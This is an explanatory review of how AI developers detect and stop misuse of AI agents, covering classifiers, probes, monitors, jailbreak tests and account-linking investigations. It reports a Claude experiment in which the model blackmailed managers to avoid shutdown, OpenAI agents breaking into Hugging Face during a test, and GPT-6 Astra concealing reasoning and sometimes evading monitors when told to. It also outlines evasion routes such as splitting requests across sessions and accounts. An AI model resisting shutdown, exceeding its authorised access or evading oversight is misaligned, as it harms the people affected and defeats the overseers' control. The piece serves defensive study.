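# Monitoring and preventing the misuse of AI agents at scale: current practice and what is unknown

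## Agent misuse and what a developer can see of it

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer for whoever directs them. Some people direct them to break into systems, defraud others or do other kinds of harm, and the companies that develop the models try to detect and stop this across millions of accounts. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) give a simulated example in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Through a series of requests, a user gets an agent to draft an email that tricks people into giving up their passwords, send it, collect the passwords and log in with them. At the 68th message of the transcript, the agent emails the stolen data to the attacker. Several of these steps, such as writing an email or logging in to an account, are tasks agents routinely do for honest users, which is a large part of why misuse is hard to detect.

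### Misuse, misalignment and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and either writes text or calls a tool, which might search the web, run code or send a message. The surrounding software then adds the tool's output to the conversation. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) defines agents more broadly, as systems that take actions towards complex goals with only limited human oversight. The loop matters most for monitoring because it leaves a record, since every action an agent takes begins as text that a model produced.

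Misuse occurs when the person directing an agent wants the harmful result. Misalignment occurs when the model takes harmful or unauthorised action that its user did not ask for. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Claude had a broad goal and access to a simulated company's email. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it blackmailed them without being asked to, threatening to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

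In a prompt injection, a third party puts the harmful instruction in something the agent reads. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which attackers hid instructions in a web page to make Google's Antigravity agent steal its own user's credentials and code. They classify such hijacking as misuse, but usage in the field is not settled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, refer only to misuse and malfunction. A developer deciding whom to ban needs a narrower sense of misuse that covers only harm the user wanted, because banning a user whose agent was hijacked by a web page punishes the victim.

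A developer may not be able to tell from a log which of these happened, since the tool call that emails out a password file can look the same in all of them. In their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues found that monitors (automated systems that review how a model is used and flag or block what looks harmful) did well on both split-up harmful requests and prompt injections when the monitors judged the agent's actions. A developer can learn from such a flag that an agent is doing something harmful, but not who wanted it to.

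### What each route to a model reveals

How much a developer can see depends on how the user reaches the model. When someone uses the developer's own chat app, every message passes through the developer's servers, and the developer also holds an account record and, for paying users, payment details. A coding agent is a program that edits files and runs commands, often on the user's own machine. The model usually still runs on the developer's servers, so the commands it issues and the results it reads pass through them too. The developer can't see anything that never comes back to the model, such as what a script does after the agent has launched it and moved on.

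When a developer hosts the model, its detection systems can draw on many kinds of data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists user queries, model responses, conversation history, past interactions, the model's written reasoning and its internal activity.

Customers can also connect their own software to the model through an API. The developer receives the requests and responses, but the customer's software runs the tools and controls what it reports back about them. The developer identifies customers by their access keys, and when a key is stolen, the name and payment details on the account point to the victim instead of the attacker. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

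When another company builds a product on the model, the developer may see all the content without knowing which user it came from, because thousands of people can use the product through a single customer account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that such customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled form of the user's name or email address that stays the same across requests. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar arrangement for a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With an identifier in place, OpenAI can block one person without blocking the product's other users, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* makes the customer responsible for stopping that person from opening a new account.

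Cloud resellers are the most confusing route, because their terms differ from one reseller to the next and have changed within months:

- On Bedrock, the model service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, models run in accounts that AWS owns and that model developers cannot enter. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted Anthropic's strongest models had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. By November AWS had reversed this. Under AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps the content for up to 30 days and may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, but it does not pass the content on. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. It is also AWS that questions a suspect customer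 and suspends access.
- Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for a group of outside models that it designates "Advanced AI", which includes Claude Fable and several of OpenAI's GPT models, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools over the logs. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic. Google handles the billing and usage limits, as Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains. Google Cloud also sells a version of the service that Anthropic manages.
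- Microsoft does its own abuse monitoring for the OpenAI models it hosts, and OpenAI does not get the prompts or outputs. For Claude the roles are reversed, at least according to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn that cites the company's documentation: Anthropic runs the model and processes the content, while Microsoft holds the identity and billing records.

Anthropic can examine a customer's use of Claude Fable 5 through Google but not through AWS. In some of these arrangements, one company holds the content and another knows who is paying for the use.

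Developers cannot see what people do with downloaded model weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, and Bengio and colleagues note that people can use and modify such models without the original developer's oversight. They also report that many open-weight models already circulate in versions retrained to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards.

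### From a single request to several providers

Even when a developer has all the content, what it finds depends on whether it looks at one request or at months of activity. The smallest unit is the interaction, which is one request to a model and its response. A session is the full record of one agent task, with its messages, tool calls and results. The larger units, in increasing order, are the account, a group of accounts that the same people control, and the services of several providers.

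In a hypothetical fraud, someone asks an agent for a polite letter telling customers that a supplier has changed its bank account. The interaction looks harmless because accounts departments write such letters all the time. The full session, in which the agent also lays out the letter and saves it as a template, looks harmless too. But earlier that week, the same account had one agent list a region's building projects, with the supplier and finance contact for each, and had another register web addresses that differ by a letter from the suppliers' own. Anyone who reads the sessions together can recognise a plan to divert payments. If the fraudster uses a different account for each session, only an investigator who can link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card, will see the plan. If the list and the letter come from different companies' models, neither company has enough evidence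 to recognise the plan unless they share information.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this kind of splitting helps an attacker. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail, into innocuous parts and gave the parts to nine models. An attempt succeeded if it obtained at least half of the components on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts followed one another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, and two projects are a small sample from which to generalise. Still, one would expect splitting to help, since a model that starts each session afresh receives only one part of the plan and cannot detect the whole.

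A developer that keeps records by account is better placed than the model to detect misuse. Isak and Dressman propose a detector that adds up what each user has obtained over time, but they assume the attacker sticks to one user ID. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the same gap in industry practice, where people can get around monitors built from prompted language models by breaking a request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across accounts.

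### Recall, false alarms and the base rate

Three quantities describe how well a monitor does. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all use that is harmful, which is a property of the traffic rather than the monitor.

The base rate of misuse matters more than people tend to expect. Imagine a service with a million sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 90 harmful sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in the benchmarks researchers build to study it, and they report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. A monitor at that limit would flag almost 100,000 harmless sessions a day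 on the imagined service. Recall therefore means little without the false positive rate, and predicting how many flags will be correct also requires an estimate of the base rate, which is hard to get.

### What agents change

A chatbot's harmful answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can send the email or copy the database itself. If the copying is flagged an hour later, the data has already been taken. Agent tasks can also run for hours and involve hundreds of steps. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that filters and refusals work best when misuse consists of a single harmful request, and much less well when the harm builds up over a long sequence of actions.

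One person can also run many agents at once. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. Anthropic presents these as notable cases, not as typical misuse. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, the ability to set agents to work together, has replaced technical skill as the dividing line between low-risk and high-risk actors. This analysis covers only people Anthropic caught, and those it missed may be different.

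Some work is dual-use, meaning it serves defenders or researchers as well as attackers. A security firm searching a client's server for flaws gives an agent much the same instructions as an attacker would, and the agent takes much the same steps. The firm has the owner's permission and the attacker does not, but the session may not show this. Chatbots raise this problem too, but with an agent the developer is deciding whether to interrupt a job that may be half done.

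### Where the effort belongs

People who work on agent misuse disagree about where to put the effort. Some would monitor all use and layer safeguards so that one catches what another misses, which is close to the practice the Frontier Model Forum describes. Others would restrict who gets the most capable models. Gardhouse and colleagues find this somewhat more promising than filters, though it gives no control over what people do once they have access. Advocates of customer privacy want less surveillance, and the security analysts at Securosis objected to the sharing of Bedrock data, arguing that regulated firms had chosen the service because model developers never saw their prompts. Others would spend more on defending the targets, for example with tools that find flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers do. Some also want outsiders to check the developers' work, because companies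 that set their own rules may set weak ones.

Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether monitors can distinguish harmful agent work from legitimate work, whether banning an account stops the operation behind it, and how much misuse goes undetected.

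## Screening requests and agent runs as they happen

Developers combine several safeguards because each one has known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published just before the company released its model GPT-6 Astra, describes three layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that check the model's inputs and outputs, and later work to find and disrupt the people who got through anyway. An attacker has to get past all of these, usually many times. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI says it is less worried about one dangerous answer about biological weapons slipping past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. On this view, the safeguards succeed if they make the project too slow and frustrating to finish.

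Layering defenses helps only if the layers fail on different attacks. Suppose refusal training fails against 10% of attacks and a classifier also misses 10%. If the failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If wording that gets past the model's refusals also gets past the classifier, close to 10% of attacks succeed and the second layer adds almost nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains its refusals on biology separately from its classifiers.

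Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards meet the standard it set itself for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Anthropic redacted the public version, partly to withhold information that attackers could use.

### One request through the layers

Someone who has stolen a login for a clinic's server could give it to a coding agent, claim to be a contractor moving the clinic's records to a new host, and ask the agent to find the patient database and copy it to an outside address.

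The agent's underlying model is the first safeguard. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text and has no tendency to refuse anything. They train it on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, and reward it for answers that human raters or another AI rate as good. OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks to this training, so that the model learns to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful text. The trained model would probably refuse if the thief asked it outright to steal patient records. But the contractor story makes the request look like ordinary work, and the model has little besides the conversation to judge it by.

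If the model complies with the request, an activation classifier may catch it. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). An activation classifier, or probe, usually computes a weighted sum of these numbers. If h is the list of activations at one token, the probe computes w·h + b and converts the result into a probability that the text is harmful. To find the weights w and the constant b, developers run harmful and harmless conversations through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the sums separate the two groups.

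Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. But activations differ between models, so developers have to train a new probe for each model. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that probes may perform poorly on examples unlike their training data. When activations look suspicious, OpenAI's system pauses the text streaming to the user and runs a separate check for harmful content. It blocks the rest of the text if the content is harmful and resumes the stream if not. OpenAI uses this mechanism only for what it calls higher-risk use cases.

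The next layer is a text classifier, which reads words instead of activations. It is a separate language model, often a small one, that developers train on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to break a rule. It can read the user's request, the model's response or both. An agent's response includes tool calls, and its next input includes their results, so the classifier could read both the list of patient names that came back from a tool call and the command just after it that copies the clinic's database.

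OpenAI runs a two-tier text check on all Astra conversations. The first tier decides only whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry, not whether it is harmful. A job involving server logins and a database transfer might well count as cybersecurity and go to the second tier, a model that reasons before it answers, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The safety reasoner compares the response with a list of threat categories and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk one. An ordinary language model can also act as a reviewer without special training if a developer gives it the rules and the conversation and asks for a verdict, but this tends to cost more and take longer per request.

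A reviewer that sees the full session, not just the last message, might notice that the supposed contractor didn't know the database's name, or asked the agent to delete the server's logs afterwards.

Once a check has flagged something, the developer can block the response, pause the run, end it, or let it continue and mark it for later review. Tool calls are a convenient point to step in, because a command does nothing until its text reaches the software that runs it. If an agent issues a command to copy patient records, for example, the developer can hold it for a second or two until the review finishes, before any records are copied. Asking the user to confirm the command is a weaker safeguard, which helps when the agent has strayed from its instructions but not when the user intends to steal the records and will confirm.

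### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has documented one set of text classifiers in unusual detail. It built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with CBRN weapons through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. A language model used this list to write examples of permitted and prohibited requests and responses as training data (Sharma, Tong et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The researchers then had the examples rephrased, translated and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks. If the rules change, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data.

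The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other read the response as the model produced it. After every token, the second classifier estimated whether the finished answer would be harmful, so that it could stop the answer partway.

Anthropic tested a prototype by giving outside attackers ten forbidden questions and offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten. The 183 people who tried spent an estimated 3,000 hours in total and did not find one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less strict version. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 4.4% got through this version, compared with 86% for the same model without classifiers. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the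 model.

These results come from two different systems. Human attackers spent 3,000 hours attacking the strict prototype, but the low refusal rate for honest users belongs to its successor. The classifiers made jailbreaking much harder, but when Anthropic opened an updated version to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

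### The cost of checking everything

An overhead of nearly a quarter on all traffic is high when almost all of it is harmless, so developers reduce the overhead by checking in stages.

Suppose a strong reviewing model costs half as much to run as the agent session it reviews. Reviewing every session would add 50% to the developer's computing bill. If the developer instead runs a first check that costs 1% of a session, and sends only the sessions it flags to the strong reviewer, the added cost is much lower. If the check flags 2% of sessions, the total added cost is 1% + (2% × 50%) = 2%. If a more sensitive check flags 10%, the total rises to 6%.

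Sending only flagged sessions to the strong reviewer saves computing but lowers recall, because the reviewer never receives the harmful sessions that the first check misses. If the first check flags 95% of harmful sessions and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Developers therefore have reason to make the first check oversensitive, since a false alarm at that stage uses some computing and perhaps causes a short delay, while one at the second stage interrupts somebody's work.

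*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers on this plan. Anthropic first replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the response together, because a dangerous answer can look harmless without the question. It then put a lighter classifier in front. Together with newer models and a more efficient pipeline, this gave similar robustness to the exchange classifier while cutting the added computing by a factor of 5.4.

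Next they added probes, which raised a training problem that also matters for agents. A probe scores every token, but the label "harmful" applies to a whole conversation, and most tokens in a harmful conversation are innocuous. A probe trained to label all of them harmful will flag innocent openings. The researchers averaged the scores over neighbouring tokens and, in training, gave the most weight to the tokens that mattered most for the classification. A probe trained this way can score the opening of a conversation as harmless and still respond strongly when the harmful part arrives. Probes combined with the external classifiers worked better than the classifiers alone.

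The final system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In roughly 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability. Compute use and the refusal rate both improved on the 2025 results. But these results concern dangerous knowledge about CBRN weapons, where a single answer may be enough to cause harm, and they provide little evidence about screening an agent that moves through someone's network using commands that administrators also use.

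Anthropic has since tried another check that requires little computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation immediately after responding. The system appends a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused the request, and how urgently a person should look at the case, along with a one-sentence explanation. Most of the computation in reviewing a long conversation goes into reading it. Claude has just read the conversation and the intermediate results are still in memory, so the check adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output.

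On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the 78% measures agreement with another monitor, so it leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier missed. A user who has talked the model into helping probably also has some influence on its assessment, since the same model judges the conversation. And because the assessment comes after the response, it cannot prevent that response, though in a long agent run it may come before the next step.

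Screening can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain for screening the company's internal use of its models, starting with activation probes and continuing through a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation to human responders.

### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 as its first model rated "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its risk framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its refusal training for the release, and reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

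OpenAI measured the 91.5% on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround Astra in normal use. The figure therefore does not directly measure how often an attack on the real service would succeed, and in that respect it understates the service's protection.

In other respects the test may make the model look safer than it is. Its prompts are a fixed set that attacking AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. As OpenAI points out, low scores are to be expected for those models, so part of the gap between 59% and 91.5% comes from how the test was built. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond familiar attacks. But real attackers will adapt to Astra itself, and they can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have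 about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may be much better protected than others, but the refusal rate per prompt still doesn't measure the chance of stopping someone who keeps trying.

OpenAI ran a second test in which attackers adjusted their approach over several messages, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

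A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses legitimate requests too. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 87.5% on the cyber test, but OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests.

Attacks on Astra with its safeguards switched on give more useful evidence about the whole service. OpenAI's testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the company's internal safety policies, found that known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on ExploitBench, a test of a model's ability to exploit software flaws. They also found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private security firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. These results suggest that breaking the safeguards takes considerable skill and effort, but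 the internal testers' success means that a well-resourced group might still manage it.

SecureBio, an outside organisation that works on biological risks, tested the safeguarded Astra model on biology requests. It found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 1% to 4.7%.

OpenAI deliberately withholds much of Astra's cybersecurity capability by default. For example, the default settings block agents from searching for software flaws on a large scale unless the user belongs to a trusted access programme. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4% under the default settings and 92% under the settings for verified defenders. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that the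 company acknowledged these limits will prevent some legitimate defensive work.

#### Stricter treatment of higher-risk accounts

When OpenAI assesses an account as higher risk, it switches Astra to a more cautious setting that refuses most of the dual-use work it would otherwise allow. It also gives its monitors more context for these users, which should help against tasks split across several requests. But OpenAI has to suspect the account first, so a person who opens a new account for each step may never trigger this wider monitoring.

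#### Monitoring for misalignment

OpenAI has also put a separate monitor on Astra's use of tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the monitor covers all external use of the model that involves tools, and that running it takes significant compute. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and looks for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without authorisation or making destructive changes that nobody requested. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the run. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

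Monitoring coverage varies by product. The monitoring described in the OpenAI system card excludes Chat Completions, one of the company's programming interfaces, because it does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. On the newer Responses interface, some customers send each request without any identifier that ties it to the previous one. The monitor still checks these requests and can send alerts, but it can't assemble them into a full run or pause the run automatically.

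The monitor compares what the agent does with what the user asked for, so it has nothing to flag when an agent faithfully carries out a fraudster's instructions. It may help against prompt injections, but OpenAI relies on the misuse classifiers and the safety reasoner against fraudsters.

The misalignment monitor also runs alongside the agent without holding each action for approval. This keeps the agent fast, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. Another weakness is that the monitor relies on the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A malicious customer could try giving it the same instruction.

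#### OpenAI's November account

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers its models from training to release, on 18 November 2026. It followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents, during a security test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. This is wider in one way than the September commitment, which concerned Astra, but some external use is still unmonitored.

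The September test results may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, and refusal rates differ even within the original GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.8% on the cyber jailbreak test, compared with 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Cyber screening at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic also blocks some cyber misuse in real time. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) report that the company's most capable models now have safeguards that detect and block prohibited requests. Their examples are developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and stealing data in bulk. Higher-risk dual-use work goes through a programme that verifies defenders. OpenAI similarly blocks some work for everyone and opens other work to verified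 users.

Since an agent sends a new request to the model at every step, blocking a request can stop a run partway through. This works best when a single step is plainly harmful. The most dangerous operation in Anthropic's data, an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, would have been hard to recognise from any single step. The attackers used Claude for 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Unlike those accounts, they had an agent link the techniques together and decide what to do next with little human involvement. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect such patterns, including runs in which the AI chooses new targets or methods as it goes.

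Google DeepMind has studied probes for the same problem. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares its work with Anthropic's and finds that both use probes to check everything first and a language model to examine the suspicious cases. Anthropic's probes draw on every layer of the model's network and judge the request together with the response, while Google's use a single middle layer and read only the input. Google also worked on the harder subject of cyber attacks, and reported that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

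An input-only check can act before the model has written anything. In an agent run, it also covers the results of earlier tool calls, because they come back as input. But it can't catch a harmful command until the agent has issued it and the output has returned. A monitor that also reads the response may be able to stop the command before it runs.

Google and Meta have also released safety classifiers for other companies to use. The Frontier Model Forum lists Google's ShieldGemma, which comes in sizes from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and lets customers adapt its harm categories. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines several detection methods for agents, and its CodeShield component uses fixed rules instead of a language model to scan AI-written code for insecure patterns. Fixed rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but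 they miss problems that depend on context. These tools can help a business run an open-weight model responsibly, but they don't stop an attacker from running the same model without them.

### Harms that later detection cannot undo

A false alarm can interrupt an agent in the middle of a legitimate task. OpenAI warns that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Developers therefore have to decide which harms justify an interruption and which an investigator can review later.

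One consideration is whether anyone can reverse the harm. A later ban can't undo the damage when an agent has copied patient records, wiped a company's backups, sent a payment to a criminal's account or released code that spreads by itself. It also can't take back workable instructions for a weapon that someone has already received. OpenAI's worst cases for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems and a major intrusion into international financial systems. In each case, a few minutes' delay in detection could matter a great deal.

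It also matters whether the attacker still needs the model to cause harm. An attacker who uses an agent to map a company's network or list targets usually has to come back for the next stage, which gives the developer time to review the account. But once an agent has written malware, the attacker can run it for months without sending the developer another request. This is a good reason to block ransomware development at the time of the request, even though nobody has yet been harmed.

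Guru and colleagues recorded 13,873 actions, which give a rough idea of how much activity falls into the most urgent categories. Moving stolen data out of a network accounted for 2.8% of them, and another 2.8% were classed as "impact", which means destroying, encrypting or disrupting a victim's systems. Moving from one machine to another inside a network made up only 0.7%, but it was the strongest sign of a high-risk attacker. Most of the accounts used Claude mainly for preparation, such as writing malicious code and making it harder to detect. The later stages of attacks became more common over the year, so these shares could change quickly.

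The strictest real-time checks could focus on a fairly small set of actions, such as bulk transfers, destructive commands and logins to new machines. A developer can justify holding these actions until a strong automated reviewer has checked them. Microsoft has employees assess content when its automated classifiers are uncertain, but human review is too slow here because an agent can copy a database before a person opens the case.

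## Investigating misuse and banning accounts

Investigators can spend days comparing records from thousands of accounts, while real-time checks must finish in seconds and often cover only one conversation. Investigations come too late to prevent the first harm, but they can uncover operations in which every request looks innocent on its own.

One such operation was a network of more than 20 dating apps that a China-based studio built with Claude. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Nothing inside a conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it, so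 a classifier checking a single exchange would probably not have flagged it.

### Summarising sessions and grouping them

People can't read millions of sessions, so Anthropic's published methods first use a language model to summarize each one in a few sentences. In the supplier fraud described earlier, the summaries of three sessions might be "listed building projects and finance contacts", "registered web addresses" and "drafted a letter about new bank details". Software needs much less computation to compare these summaries than to compare the full transcripts.

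Anthropic described the first well-known system of this kind, Clio, in 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*). Claude first notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as what the user wanted. A second model converts each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then uses these numbers to group similar notes. Claude writes a title and description for each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.

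In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right topics 94% of the time. In real traffic, it found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to mass-produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked alarming. It also revealed that Anthropic's classifiers had missed some harmful content when users asked for a translation, and had wrongly flagged job seekers who wanted help with their CVs.

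Grouping by topic, which works best when many accounts do the same thing, works badly when one person does several different things. In the supplier fraud, for example, the three sessions would probably be grouped separately, with market research, website administration and business letters. The rule that drops small groups would also hide an operation run from a few accounts.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a method that groups interactions by user instead. Anthropic developed it for "computer use", a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer through its screen. A model summarises each interaction, then condenses those summaries into an overview of how the service is being used, which a reviewer can check for signs of misuse. The paper gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a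 button on a website. The user might be testing the site or committing click fraud, which makes advertisers pay for fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from one click, but might be able to from an overview of ten thousand clicks on adverts.

The researchers called this early research. An obvious weakness is that every round of summarising discards detail. If an agent runs 500 routine commands and one that copies a password file, the copying can appear in the second summary only if it appeared in the first.

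Anthropic's 2026 reports describe results in more detail than the tools behind them, but they do mention the use of summaries. For the study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues summarized each account's activity and extracted the attack techniques from the summaries. The urgency ratings in Claude's self-assessments could help investigators decide which cases to open first. Investigators can also start from a group of users they are already concerned about. For example, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with the research institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

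### Linking accounts to one another

To find the supplier fraud, an investigator has to discover that three accounts are connected. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) lists the clues the company used in one set of cases: IP addresses, the technical data attached to each request, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In traffic that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, as though someone were spreading a workload evenly across them.

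A shared payment card is stronger evidence that two accounts have the same operator than a shared VPN address is, because few strangers share a card but thousands may use the same VPN, a service that hides its users' locations. By Bayes' rule, if the clues are independent, the odds that two accounts have the same operator are the starting odds multiplied by a factor for each clue. That factor is how many times more often the clue appears among accounts with the same operator than among accounts with different operators.

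As a made-up example, suppose the starting odds are 1 to 10,000. A shared VPN address with a factor of 50 raises them to 1 to 200, so a ban based on that alone would nearly always fall on an unrelated person. A shared card with a factor of 5,000 and matching bursts of activity with a factor of 20 would together raise the starting odds to 10 to 1, and a developer that acts on those odds will be wrong about one link in eleven.

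Resellers break the assumption of independence. A reseller opens many accounts and sells access to people who can't or don't want to sign up themselves, so its customers share cards, addresses and timing without knowing one another. Anthropic investigated an account that had been used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account's operator had logged in through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Investigators found the reseller through the infrastructure, but they could distinguish the customer who wrote the grant application from the others only by the content of the messages.

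### Human investigation, bans and notices

Investigators often learn who is behind an account from the work documents that its user writes with AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked influence campaign whose operators asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports, which revealed what they were doing to avoid exposure. Anthropic found that a researcher who was redesigning toxins had used Claude to write quarterly progress reports on work for a national research programme, but had asked it to keep the descriptions of some toxins and viral proteins vague.

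Investigators can also check what happened outside the model. In the same influence campaign, OpenAI matched an image edited with its tools to a post on X by an account that was probably fake. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes who seems to be behind the accounts and then what they did, a format the company often uses for such cases. It concludes only that the accounts likely originated in China, partly because the operators wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Many innocent people do both, so investigators also need supporting evidence from the content.

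Banning an account requires less proof than naming a culprit. Anthropic banned the toxin researcher, and another researcher who was building a catalogue of venoms, for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. It had not established that either wanted a weapon. Its biology classifier had allowed most of their work by design, because the same compounds could become medicines. The official reason for a ban may therefore not reflect the harm that worried the investigators.

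Developers also have milder options than a ban. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail.

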